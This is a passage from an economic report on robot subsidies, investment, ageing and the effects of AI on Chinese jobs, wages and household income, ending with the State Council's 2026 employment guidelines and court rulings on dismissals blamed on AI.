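Other reforms also seem to add more output than robot subsidies do. In Ma's model, a 20 percent robot subsidy raises output by 1.2 percent. In Bonthuis and colleagues' model, later retirement raises GDP by 5.6 percent by 2050. Moving more young rural people into cities, so that 74 percent of the population is urban instead of 66, adds another 6 percent. The gap is wide, though the two models differ in too many ways for a precise comparison.

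### Investment and technology before consumption

Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, is the best-known Chinese advocate of putting investment first. He argues that household spending can keep growing only if incomes rise, that incomes rise only with productivity, and that productivity depends on new technology and better industries, which need investment. Yu Yongding, a former adviser to the central bank, has made a similar case for public investment in infrastructure. *Why manufacturing is still key to China's development goals*, by Fan at Cambridge, argues that China can't reach its 2035 goals without stronger manufacturing, in traditional industries as well as advanced ones. Chinese officials told the IMF that they expect the spread of AI to raise productivity growth significantly.

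Growth theory supports this view. In 1961 the economist Edmund Phelps worked out how much a country should invest to get the highest consumption per person in the long run. In the standard model, the best investment share of GDP equals capital's contribution to production. If 10 percent more capital raises output by 5 percent, that contribution is one half, and the country should invest half of its GDP.

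Bonthuis and colleagues assume that capital's share of income in China is one half. On that assumption, China invests too little to maximise long-run consumption, even though investment was 38.8 percent of GDP in 2025. Cutting investment to 30 percent of GDP would raise household and government consumption for about ten years, because people could spend the difference at once while the capital stock adjusted slowly. In the long run, consumption would be about 12 percent lower than at the 2025 investment rate.

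If capital instead contributes only a third, the usual figure for rich countries, the same cut would raise consumption straight away and leave it about where it started in the long run, so the extra investment would not have benefited households. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on capital's contribution, which nobody can measure well. One half is probably too high, since economists usually infer the figure from the share of income that does not go to workers. In China that share includes land rents, monopoly profits and returns that depend on subsidies. Idle solar factories also add to the capital stock without adding to output.

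Those who want more investment also point out that the average Chinese worker has much less capital than an American or Japanese one. This is true, but it does not show that China invests too little, because workers who produce less usually have less capital. A better test is how much capital China has for each yuan of output. In the standard model this ratio settles at:

capital ÷ yearly output = investment share of GDP ÷ (growth rate + depreciation rate)

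Bonthuis and colleagues put depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year, at 10 percent. At that rate, with investment at 38.8 percent of GDP and growth of 4.5 percent, China's capital settles at about 2.7 times yearly output. The United States invests about 21 percent of GDP and grows about 2 percent a year, so its capital settles at 1.75 times output. On these figures, a unit of capital supports about a third less output in China than in the United States. More machines of the same kind would add little. The IMF agrees, and lists falling returns to investment among the reasons it expects China's growth to slow to 3.4 percent by 2030.

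The technology half of the argument is therefore stronger than the investment half. New kinds of machines can raise output without the same falling returns, and so can better-trained people. N-IUSSP's *China*, a summary of demographic research, argues that skills and productivity can replace the gains China once got from a growing supply of workers, which supports training as much as robots.

Lin's claim that consumption follows income also holds up well, but it doesn't cover how much of national income goes to households, and in China that share fell in the 2000s.

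### Vacancies alongside unemployment

Factory owners say they can't find workers. Xiao (2020), in *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation*, interviewed Shen Kaikai, whose factory in Zhejiang makes parts for diesel generators and employed about 250 people. When a machine replaced five of ten workers on a task, Shen moved those five to other work, often on a new production line. For firms like this, automation relieves a shortage without putting anyone out of work. Shen thought he could reassign workers because the factory was automating slowly.

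The best-known figure for the national shortage comes from the education ministry, which forecast a gap of nearly 30 million manufacturing workers by 2025 (Nurmamat, *China's factories are wrestling with labour shortages. Age-old prejudice partly explains why*). The figure is hard to believe, because China has about 122 million manufacturing employees and a gap of that size would leave one factory job in five empty.

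Job centre figures from Foshan, a factory city in Guangdong, do not show a severe shortage of factory workers. Employers offered 104 jobs for every 100 job seekers in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Foshan Human Resources and Social Security Bureau. In the second quarter they offered 92, and manufacturers' vacancies fell from 46,556 to 35,772. The largest shortage was of couriers. These centres handle only part of the city's hiring, and demand varies with the seasons, but a city with a severe shortage of factory workers would not have more job seekers than jobs.

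Some kinds of workers are still scarce. Late in 2025 the Foshan Human Resources and Social Security Bureau listed operators of industrial robots among the city's hardest posts to fill. In Beijing, 54 of the 100 occupations most short of workers were in services, including couriers, waiters and carers for the elderly, and 24 were in production, according to the Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *Supply and Demand at Beijing's Public Job Centres* for the last quarter of 2025. Ageing will make the shortage of carers worse, and industrial robots can do little about it.

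High turnover also produces vacancies, even where there is no shortage of workers. At the 31 percent yearly resignation rate in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, a factory with 1,000 workers has to hire 310 people a year to stay the same size. If each post takes a month to fill, about 26 are empty at any time. The labour ministry began a pilot programme in 39 cities in late 2025 to help manufacturers recruit and keep staff, according to Caixin Global's *China launches sweeping pilot program to fix factory labor mismatch* (2025).

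Vacancies and unemployment can coexist because the unemployed don't want, or can't do, the jobs on offer. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 was 14.9 percent in June 2026, according to *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026), and many of them are graduates. IANS's *China's factories face problem as youngsters shun blue-collar jobs* (2026) reports that young people regard technical training as lower in status than a degree. Long hours matter too, as urban workers average 220 a month. A factory that can't hire at its present wage might be able to at a higher one, but a robot subsidy reduces its incentive to raise pay. Households would probably gain more from the higher wage.

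Older manual workers face the opposite problem. In Yang (2026), *Blue-collar workers propelled China's rise. Their jobs are vanishing*, they blame the loss of jobs on automation, firms moving abroad and the collapse in construction. Farming still employs 22 percent of China's workers, at about a third of average output per worker, according to CIIP. This implies that other workers produce about 3.5 times as much as a farmer on average. Moving one percent of the workforce out of farming could therefore add up to 0.9 percent to GDP, though the gain would be smaller in practice because many farmers are old. The number of rural migrants grew only 0.5 percent in 2025, and since 2008 many migrants have left factories for shops, restaurants and delivery work, where they produce less, CIIP finds.

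### What subsidies add when wages are rising

Wages alone give firms a strong reason to automate. Cheng and colleagues report that real pay in Chinese manufacturing rose 9.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. They also cite figures from Dongguan, a factory city that began subsidising robots in 2014. By the end of 2015, 1,262 firms had applied, with investments of more than 10 billion yuan that cut 71,000 jobs, or about 141,000 yuan per job. Factory labour cost about 3.30 dollars an hour in 2015, so a worker on 220 hours a month cost about 55,000 yuan a year. The machines would have paid for themselves in about two and a half years without a subsidy. Applicants may have exaggerated the savings, but even at half the reported savings, the machines would have paid for themselves in about five years.

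In the earlier robot example, a 20 percent grant lowered the yearly wage saving needed to make a robot worth buying from 71,300 to 62,700 yuan. The wages a robot saves would grow from the lower figure to the higher one in about 2.6 years if wages rise 5 percent a year, or about 1.3 years if they rise 10 percent. As long as wages keep rising, the grant therefore affects when the firm buys the robot more than whether it does.

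That makes the timing of the subsidies awkward. A robot bought in 2026 that lasts eight years will wear out in 2034, before the number of people below retirement age starts to fall. The subsidy brings job losses forward into a decade when China has plenty of workers and high youth unemployment. The best counterargument is that subsidising robots now helps Chinese suppliers learn to make them more cheaply, and factories learn to use them, before workers become scarce. That could be right, but it is a stronger argument for subsidising research and training than for subsidising purchases.

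The threat of losing whole industries is a stronger argument. Chinese factory labour already cost more in 2015 than labour in Vietnam, India or Thailand. Suppose a factory with 1,000 workers can automate and keep 700 of them, or stay as it is and perhaps move abroad. Automating saves jobs on average if the factory would otherwise have a more than 30 percent chance of leaving. The chance may well be that high for some makers of clothes and simple electronics. But the textile, leather and clothing industries bought only about 2 percent of the robots installed in China in 2024, so most of the money for robots goes to industries such as cars, where the risk is lower.

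### Ageing, demand and who gets the gains

Ageing reduces demand as well as labour, but retired people spend more of their income than workers do. In the model by Bonthuis and colleagues, household saving falls from 28 percent of income in 2024 to 14 percent in 2050. If household income stayed at 60 percent of GDP, that change would raise household consumption by about 8 percent of GDP, more than twice what the IMF expects from social spending and hukou reform. Bonthuis and colleagues think the model somewhat overstates the fall because it ignores saving for heirs.

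Investment demand falls too, since an economy with fewer workers needs fewer machines, offices and homes. In the model it falls by more than saving does, and interest rates drop by a percentage point. The resulting surplus of savings makes it harder to argue that firms need cheap credit to invest. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) surveys work by Chinese economists who also expect ageing to encourage automation while holding back demand for services.

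Whether productivity gains reach households depends on the channel:

- **Wages** have risen quickly in China, but household income grew slightly more slowly than GDP in the first three quarters of 2026.
- **Prices** pass on some of the gain. Late in 2025 manufacturers were cutting factory prices although their costs were rising, according to the HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute's *PMI Quarterly On China Manufacturing* (2026). Foreign buyers share these cuts, and producer prices have since gone up.
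- **Pensions** for urban employees rise with the average urban wage, so they grow with productivity only if wages do. Rural pensions come to about 3 percent of GDP per person, or some 3,000 yuan a year, and rise only when the government decides to raise them.

Pension contributions are about 5 percent of GDP. If automation cut the labour share from 50 to 45 percent, pension funds would lose about half a percent of GDP a year while the number of pensioners was growing.

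### Japan and South Korea

Japan used more robots than any other country until China overtook it in 2016, and its working-age population has been shrinking since the mid-1990s. South Korea has the highest robot density in the world, and its working-age population began to fall in the late 2010s. The table gives approximate figures from both countries' national accounts.

| Share of GDP, % | Japan, 1990 | Japan, 2023 | South Korea, 2000 | South Korea, 2023 |
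|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 50 | 55 | 54 | 49 |
| Employees' pay | about 50 | about 50 | 43 | 47 |

Pay held steady as a share of income in Japan and rose in South Korea, so on this measure neither country supports the fear that robots must drive down workers' share. But the measure overstates how well workers did in both countries, because many self-employed people became employees over these years and their income began to count as pay. If the earnings of the self-employed are included throughout, the labour share fell in Japan.

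Japan's rising consumption share does little to support the case for automation either. It rose largely because investment fell after the property crash of the early 1990s, while real wages hardly grew for decades. Japan also had fewer robots in 2016 than in the late 1990s, so automation explains little of what happened in between.

South Korea is a more worrying comparison for China than Japan is. Its workers received a larger share of GDP than Japan's did, but its households spent a smaller share. Low pensions are a likely reason, because they encourage people to save. South Korea spends less than 4 percent of GDP on public pensions, compared with about 9 percent in Japan, and about two-fifths of its elderly are poor by the usual relative measure. China spends 5.4 percent, but most of it goes to retired urban employees, so rural families' prospects in old age look much closer to those in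 South Korea than in Japan.

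## AI in offices and services

Robots mostly took over factory work, and the workers they displaced could still look for jobs in shops, restaurants, offices or delivery. Artificial intelligence now affects many of those jobs. It also affects the work graduates usually start with, such as drafting documents, keeping accounts and writing simple code. China has about 734 million workers, roughly 122 million of them in manufacturing and 160 million in farming. The other 450 million or so work in services, construction and other industries, where industrial robots had little direct effect.

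### How AI differs from a factory robot

A firm often needs only access to a cloud service to use AI, while using a robot means buying it, installing it and rearranging a production line. According to a commentary in Caixin Global (2026), AI is likely to replace labour faster than earlier machines did. In the earlier example, a robot was worth buying only if it saved about 70 percent of a worker's 100,000-yuan pay. If an AI service costs 10,000 yuan a year, it pays for itself by saving a tenth of that pay. Small firms can afford such a service without a loan, whereas Ma found that robot subsidies mostly helped firms large enough to borrow.

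The low price also makes user subsidies less important. A voucher for 30 percent of the fee would lower the break-even point from 10 to 7 percent of the worker's pay, which would change few firms' decisions. Shanghai's 600 million yuan of computing vouchers equal a year's pay for only 6,000 such workers. State money for AI developers and official pressure on firms to adopt AI probably matter more.

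Little of what firms spend on AI becomes wages, because the companies that make the models employ few people. But Chinese customers buy most of what Chinese offices and service firms produce, so if AI makes these services cheaper, more of the benefit stays in China than when robots make exports cheaper.

China's large public sector may slow AI's effect on jobs. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* points out that some white-collar workers have less to worry about because they work for the state, which has other reasons to keep them.

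### What job advertisements show

The largest Chinese study, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), covers 752.6 million job ads that appeared on five recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. It identifies the tasks in each ad and uses a language model to score each task from 0 to 1 for how far current language models could take it over. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Java programmers score about 0.64, accountants 0.49 and food-delivery riders 0.15.

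Chen and colleagues compared each occupation's share of job ads in the last quarter of 2023 with its share in early 2026. Occupations more exposed to AI lost more of their share. They estimate that an occupation as exposed as accounting would lose about 36 percent of its share relative to one as exposed as food delivery. But exposure explains only about 6 percent of the differences between occupations, so many exposed occupations did well and many others shrank for different reasons.

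Employers posted fewer ads for occupations exposed to AI, but the ads they did post listed much the same mix of tasks as before. Chen and colleagues say a weak economy could explain this pattern as well as AI could. To check whether the property slump or cuts at technology firms explained it, they left out property, construction, information and software, and found that advertised work still became less exposed to AI.

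ShanghaiTech University's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026), which seems to use the same data, estimates AI's effect by comparing exposed occupations with on-site jobs that AI can hardly do. It treats the difference in hiring since late 2023 as the effect of AI. By this measure, AI reduced hiring in exposed occupations by 2.6 percent in 2024, 30.1 percent in 2025 and 16.9 percent in early 2026. The link between exposure and falling demand was strongest for jobs that asked for one to three years of experience, five times as strong as for jobs that asked for five to ten years.

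The method assumes that office jobs and on-site jobs would have followed the same path without AI, which is doubtful. Firms in a weak economy often cut office hiring first, while demand for couriers and carers keeps growing. The estimates also fluctuate too much for a technology that spread steadily over these years. ShanghaiTech attributes the jump in 2025 to firms panicking and cutting too many posts, but a downturn in office hiring would look the same in the data.

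Another set of job ads shows a different trend in 2025. The accounting firm PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) divides occupations into four groups by exposure to AI. Ads in the most exposed group rose from about 4.4 million in 2024 to 4.6 million in 2025, while ads in less exposed groups fell. In 2025 the most exposed group still had only 53 percent as many ads as in 2018, compared with 116 percent for the least exposed group. Part of that decline followed the end of a hiring boom in 2021 and 2022, when few firms used language models. PwC's database also has only about 7.7 million Chinese ads for 2025, compared with 287 million in the study by Chen and colleagues, and it overrepresents formal employers.

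Demand for office work exposed to AI has probably weakened since 2023, especially for beginners, but how much of this is due to AI is uncertain. None of these studies counts hires or jobs, and an employer may post the same ad many times.

The evidence on pay is older, with wage data that end in 2022, before generative AI spread. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) linked 1.6 million AI-related job ads to the same family survey that the robot studies used, and compared wages in cities where AI hiring grew at different rates. Every 1,000 extra AI ads were associated with wages about 0.2 to 0.3 percent higher. The gains went to women, mainly in lower-skilled service jobs, while men's wages did not measurably change. Cities that attract AI firms usually have other advantages too. The study therefore suggests that an AI industry can benefit the city around it, but it provides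 little evidence about what happens when firms everywhere start to use AI.

### Programmers, translators and short dramas

Reports about particular occupations mix recruitment figures with personal accounts, but the table separates the two. The accounts come from *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, and from Sangdan and Tang's *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*.

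| Work | Figures | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Ads up 10.9% in January to April 2026 | An employer laid off a programmer and about 160 colleagues |
| Translation | Demand fell sharply in 2024 and began to recover by 2026 | Pay is less than half what it was years ago |
| Visual design | Demand down 21% in the first quarter of 2026 | Monthly pay fell from 10,000 yuan to between 5,000 and 8,000 |
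| Short dramas | Live-action series down about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 | A producer that switched to AI dismissed its Beijing operations team |

The figure for programmers comes from the company that runs Boss Zhipin, a large recruitment platform, as reported in Caixin Global's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026). The company makes money from job ads, so it has an interest in reporting strong hiring, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a collapse in programming jobs. Junior programmers could still be worse off. ShanghaiTech lists junior software posts among those with the largest cuts, and Liu Ning, a robotics professor at Jinan University, says in China Daily's *Artificial intelligence not all doom and gloom for jobs* (2026) that starting pay for computing graduates has fallen sharply. Liu describes firms that pair one senior programmer with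 a junior assistant and buy software to do the rest.

Translation is among the kinds of work most exposed to AI. An index by Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin gave editing and translation a score of 0.89 out of 1 in 2024, according to Li (2025). Li Qiang, a vice president of Zhaopin, told Sangdan and Tang that demand is recovering because employers now want translators who can also negotiate and receive clients. More job ads do not necessarily mean that employment or pay will return to earlier levels.

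Zhaopin's figures for early 2026 also show demand down 29 percent for editors and 23 percent for customer service staff. But many of the workers Sangdan and Tang interviewed said AI was not the only cause of layoffs, and the main pressures remained falling company revenue and the wider slowdown. The causes are hard to separate in the case of an AI data analyst who automated her own reporting work and then lost her job. Her employer was also failing to make money from AI and, by her estimate, dismissed more than 60 percent of its staff. She took a job in traditional manufacturing at 30 percent less pay. The World Bank noted in July 2026 that weaker growth in jobs and incomes was making households cautious.

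Firms sometimes cut staff before AI can do the work. Music streaming platforms dismissed the contractors who sorted songs, and their remaining employees took on the work. A music distributor who used to get answers in five minutes now waits half a day. The effect resembles that of the so-so technologies described earlier, since the contractors lost their wages and the service got worse.

Short dramas, series of very short episodes made for phones, are the clearest case of state money paying for AI that replaces service workers. Farquharson reports that the state supports AI-made content with grants and subsidies, and that state media praise the industry for creating jobs. The market now has too many AI dramas, and some viewers dislike them. Officials have recently given more support to human actors, which Farquharson compares to how they handle overcapacity in other industries. Chinese media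 have reported a 75 percent fall in live-action series, but given that source and because the figure counts productions, it is a poor guide to how many actors and crew lost work.

### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

Driving and delivery matter because displaced workers can enter these jobs quickly, with little training. Delivery riders have an exposure score of only 0.15 in studies of job ads, but that score measures what language models can do. It doesn't account for the separate threat from driverless cars and delivery robots.

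The Associated Press reports that delivery robots are spreading across the country and could threaten the livelihoods of millions of riders. It also reports that humanoid robots are sorting parcels on a small scale. Neither report includes measured job losses, and Liu Ning says most of what the public sees of humanoid robots is still demonstration. Driverless taxis have so far affected politics more than employment. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that several people in China's AI policy community said independently that a short-lived outcry over the taxis in Wuhan led officials to take AI job losses seriously.

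If driverless vehicles spread, they would reduce the number of jobs in the main fallback for people who lose other work. In the earlier factory example, 50 displaced workers found new jobs at half the pay. If delivery firms also need fewer people, some of the 50 would find no work and the rest would compete for fewer orders, so the same number of factory robots would reduce household income by more.

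### Youth unemployment

AI has had no visible effect on China's headline unemployment rate, which averaged 5.2 percent in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). Young people face a much harder job market. The official youth unemployment rate covers people aged 16 to 24 in towns and cities and has excluded students since the statistics bureau changed its method.

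| Urban unemployment in 2026, % | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24, without students | 17.9 | 18.9 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Ages 25 to 29, without students | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Ages 30 to 59 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| All ages | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

*China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the August youth unemployment rate equalled the highest since the current method began. The September and October figures come from Now Finance (2026) and TMTPost (2026). Youth unemployment rises every summer when students graduate, and the bureau blamed the season for the August increase. AI may have played a part, but a rate that only equals an earlier record is weak evidence of a new shock.

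The overall unemployment rate would barely change if AI cost some graduates their jobs. China had 12.7 million graduates in 2026, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026). If AI left 5 percent of them, or 635,000 people, without work, the overall urban rate would rise by 0.13 percentage points, assuming an urban workforce of about 480 million. The youth rate would rise by about two points, assuming that about 30 million of those workers are under 25 and that all the affected graduates are too.

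Unemployment figures also miss lower-quality work and people who leave the workforce. A graduate who delivers meals for a few hours a week counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work to prepare for the civil service exam counts as outside the workforce. Both earn and spend less than they would in an office job.

The most plausible account of how AI harms workers comes from Zhang Dandan, a Peking University economist. In Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), she explains that firms prefer to stop hiring rather than lay people off. She says many of the people who did lose jobs quickly found new ones, so the national figures stayed stable. If so, the harm falls on people looking for their first job, who start work later and earn less at first.

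### What Chinese economists expect

Nearly all the Chinese economists covered in Farquharson's October 2026 survey expect AI to hurt employment in the near term, lower incomes and weaken demand further. Some fear a vicious circle like the one in the feedback argument. The economists disagree about whether AI will create enough jobs in the long term. The survey appeared in Sinification, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates, as a preview of a paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

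One short-term argument is that, with weak demand and falling returns on investment, firms use AI mainly to cut costs. A firm with growing sales might use AI to produce more with the same staff, but a firm that can't sell more gains only the savings. Meanwhile, the number of graduates keeps rising as graduate jobs become scarcer.

The economists also disagree about flexible employment. Some see gig work as a safety net until new jobs appear, while others expect people to end up in less productive, lower-paid work. Several worry that AI will reduce the number of jobs instead of shortening everyone's hours. This matters for household income because ten people who each work a tenth less would all keep their social insurance and most of their pay, while one dismissed worker would lose both.

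Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the country's leading labour economists, argues in an essay translated by CSIS that AI differs from every earlier technology because it may eventually replace almost any occupation. According to Geopolitechs, a researcher at a think tank under the state planning agency called AI's impact on jobs "real and substantial" in a Communist Party newspaper in November 2025.

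The survey covers published arguments that Sinification selected, so it may not represent the views of Chinese economists as a whole. The near-agreement is still notable because Chinese economists have little to gain from contradicting state media, which present AI as a source of new work. In October 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, moved somewhat closer to the economists' view when it urged local governments to be careful about AI in labour-intensive industries.

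### How many new jobs there are, and what they pay

The optimistic case rests on fast growth in AI recruitment. New AI job ads on Boss Zhipin grew 8.5 percent in 2023, 36.5 percent in 2024 and 74.1 percent in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). The 2025 total was about 2.6 times the 2022 level. Ads for jobs involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, rose 455 percent from a year earlier in the three weeks after the 2026 Spring Festival, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI agent talent demand surges* (2026). However, there were very few ads for AI agent jobs in early 2025.

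The number of AI jobs is less impressive than its growth rate. PwC found 494,000 ads that asked for AI skills in 2025, or 6.4 percent of the ads in its database. That was 120,000 more than in 2024 but well below the 768,000 in 2021. About 270,000 of the 2025 ads were for people who use AI in other kinds of work, and about 230,000 were for people who develop it. Some recruiters' counts also include every job that requires AI skills. Ma (2026), *AI skills required for 4 out of 10 graduate jobs in China*, cites one recruitment portal's figures showing that two in five graduate jobs do. Many of these are ordinary jobs with an extra requirement.

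Leading AI companies employ few people. Moonshot AI has just over 300 employees, MiniMax more than 400 and Zhipu AI more than 1,000. If all three doubled in size by hiring only 2026 graduates, they would take about one in 7,000 of them.

Engineers who work on large models earn an average of 650,000 yuan a year, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai leads nation in post-Spring Festival job openings* (2026), and the best new PhDs can earn over 3 million. If each of the 230,000 developer ads led to a job at 650,000 yuan, the combined pay would be about 150 billion yuan a year, or 0.1 percent of GDP. The true figure must be smaller, because most of these jobs pay less and some replace older jobs.

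The state newspaper China Daily reported average pay of 49,600 yuan a month in what recruiters call the new economy, with about two candidates for each job, but that sample covers an elite. In the job ads that Chen and colleagues studied, 70 percent offered less than 12,000 yuan a month and fewer than 1 percent offered 50,000 or more.

The AI jobs open to ordinary workers are mostly data labelling and AI training. Sangdan and Tang report that demand for AI trainers rose 17 percent in early 2026. Farquharson found complaints on social media about low pay, repetitive tasks and training certificates that employers ignore. These complaints are anecdotal, and dissatisfied workers are more likely to post than satisfied ones. But ShanghaiTech also found that very few new job titles appeared between 2023 and 2026, and that the fastest-growing jobs were versions of existing ones.

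Jobs that AI cannot do provide better evidence for optimism. Job ads for local services, such as home repairs and deliveries ordered online, rose 62.7 percent in late 2025, and blue-collar pay in major cities rose 4.2 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Displaced office workers could take these jobs. But household income per person grew faster, by about 5 percent in 2025, so pay was rising too slowly to increase blue-collar workers' share of the economy.

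### Will AI take more from households than robots did?

So far, AI has probably affected the household income share less than robots have, which may have lowered the labour share by about one percentage point. Household income grew faster than GDP even in 2025, when ShanghaiTech's estimate of lost hiring was largest. It grew slightly slower than GDP in 2026, but the jump in industrial profits is a more likely reason than AI in offices.

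Reduced hiring also takes years to affect total wages. Suppose the most exposed occupations earn 15 percent of all wages, or 7.5 percent of GDP, and a fifth of their workers leave each year. If firms replace 16.9 percent fewer of them, based on ShanghaiTech's figure for 2026, the number of workers falls by 3.4 percent a year. Wages would then fall by about a quarter of a percent of GDP each year, matching the estimated effect of robots after four years. The decline would be slower if the people not hired earned wages elsewhere.

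In the long run, AI could have a much larger effect than robots. ShanghaiTech estimates that language models could do 35 to 42 percent of the work in exposed occupations. If firms stopped paying people for all of that work, and none of them found other jobs, total wages would fall by an amount equal to about 3 percent of GDP. Wages are also a larger share of value added in services than in factories. Lower prices for services would return part of the lost wages to households, but much office work serves other firms, which may keep the savings.

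Over ten years, AI seems more likely than not to have a larger effect than robots, though this is a judgement about a technology that is changing quickly. Subsidies would account for less of that effect, because most firms can afford to adopt AI without them.

The labour share of service industries, meaning wages as a share of value added, would be the most useful evidence for telling the effects of AI from those of a slump. In a slump, profits usually fall faster than wages, so the labour share rises. If AI is replacing workers, the labour share should fall, even in firms whose sales are growing. The statistics bureau publishes the division of national income between wages and profits only after a long delay, and does not break it down by how much firms use AI.

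Researchers could get an earlier answer from payroll or social insurance records. They could compare new recruits with experienced staff in the same occupation and firm, since a general slowdown in the firm's sales would affect both groups, while AI should mainly affect the recruits. The comparison would have to include pay, because a graduate who accepts 5,000 yuan a month instead of 8,000 still counts as hired. The family survey used in the robot studies could show whether parents of unemployed graduates are cutting their own spending to support them.

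## What the government does about lost jobs and weak demand

On 23 October 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, published guidelines through its General Office on protecting employment as AI spreads. The first five of the guidelines' 18 tasks promote AI as a source of work. For example, eastern provinces are to build core AI industries, while inland provinces take on data labelling and device manufacturing. The other tasks include training, job services, labour rights, social insurance and monitoring, and only a few deal directly with people who lose their jobs.

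### What the October guidelines require

Officials are to promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to be careful about how widely and quickly it spreads in labour-intensive industries. The State Council also encourages firms that adopt AI on a large scale to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.

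The document is a *yijian*, or "opinion", a form the cabinet uses to instruct provincial governments and ministries. It is not a law, so workers cannot sue under it, and it contains no penalties, deadlines or numerical targets. But AI Plus has a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027, so local officials have a much clearer reason to speed up AI adoption than to slow it down.

The closest thing to an obligation is a risk assessment for AI projects in fields where firms need official permission to enter the market. If such a project could cause heavy job losses, officials must assess the risk during their review, and the departments concerned must arrange support for the workers. Driverless taxis would probably be covered, since cities license them. In other fields, officials carry out assessments as local conditions allow. Most office AI falls into this looser category, because firms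 don't need a permit to subscribe to a chatbot.

Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) reports that labour departments and development and reform commissions coordinate the work at each level of government. The commissions also handle applications for the treasury-bond grants that help firms buy new equipment, so they now both promote machines and watch for the job losses those machines cause.

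The guidelines include no new budget. They refer to existing loans for firms that keep or add jobs, and to state venture capital and AI investment funds, all of which fund firms. Displaced workers can get career advice, training and job recommendations, but the only cash is unemployment insurance for those who were already insured. The guidelines' task on income distribution mostly concerns pay for AI specialists and other highly skilled staff, and would do little for a dismissed bookkeeper.

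The monitoring tasks may be the most useful. Ministries are to share data on industries and jobs, run a dedicated survey of the work that AI creates and replaces, and add AI to their existing plans for preventing mass unemployment. If the government published the survey, researchers could use it to answer many of the questions they can't answer from job advertisements.

The guidelines follow a five-year employment plan from June 2026, which also prioritised stabilising jobs in labour-intensive industries (Huang, *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*). Some Chinese economists want the government to do more. Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University told Yicai Global that social insurance should give displaced workers a stable income while they change jobs (*China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026).

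### Court rulings on dismissals blamed on AI

Workers' enforceable protection comes from the Labour Contract Law. Article 40 lets a firm dismiss someone if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one. The firm must give 30 days' notice or a month's pay, plus severance of about one month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, Article 87 doubles the severance.

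Several employers have argued that AI is such a change. Arbitrators or courts in four cities have ruled against them.

| Ruling | Worker | What the employer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, December 2025 | Map data collector, hired in 2009 | Automated the collection of map data | Dismissal unlawful |
| Hangzhou, April 2026 | Supervisor who checked the output of AI models | Offered a lower post with a 40% pay cut | More than 260,000 yuan in damages |
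| Guangzhou, June 2026 | Graphic designer with over three years' service | Paid 41,000 yuan, discussed only severance | 35,000 yuan more |
| Yantai, November 2026 | Cashier, hired in 2015 | Automated its accounts and abolished the post | 78,000 yuan more |

The Beijing panel held that the firm had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and was passing the risk on to its employee, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The Hangzhou court reasoned that a major change usually means something like a relocation or a merger, and that a job paying 15,000 yuan a month was not a reasonable substitute for one paying 25,000. In Yantai, the company had judged the cashier unfit for its vacancies before discussing them, and its trade union objected to the dismissal, the local news site Shuimu reports.

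The rulings leave room for some dismissals over AI, although headlines have said that AI is no excuse. In the Guangzhou case, arbitrators sided with the company before two courts overruled them, according to China Youth Daily. The judge, Chen Shiyuan, told Workers' Daily that there is no blanket answer. A court has to ask whether AI's takeover of that kind of job was unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control, and whether the work has gone for good, with no way to keep the person on through training or a transfer. The Guangzhou firm lost partly because it still employed designers, so a company that no longer needed any would have a better case.

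Employers can also use Article 41, which allows mass layoffs after a "major technological innovation" if the firm consults its staff and reports its plan to the labour authorities. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor, told Workers' Daily that replacing people with AI falls under this article. Few employers have used it, because the standard is unclear and the procedure is strict and expensive. If AI layoffs become larger, more firms may decide the procedure is worth the cost.

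The damages delay dismissals more than they prevent them. Suppose a worker earns 8,000 yuan a month and has nine years' service. Lawful severance is 72,000 yuan, and an unlawful dismissal costs the firm another 72,000. If the worker's pay and social insurance come to 120,000 yuan a year and the AI service that replaces them costs 10,000, the firm recovers the extra 72,000 in about eight months. For someone with one year's service, the extra cost is one month's pay.

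The rulings therefore protect long-serving staff best and do nothing for graduates who are never hired, yet job advertisements suggest that AI has reduced demand most for beginners. The rulings might also make firms more reluctant to offer permanent contracts, though no one has measured this.

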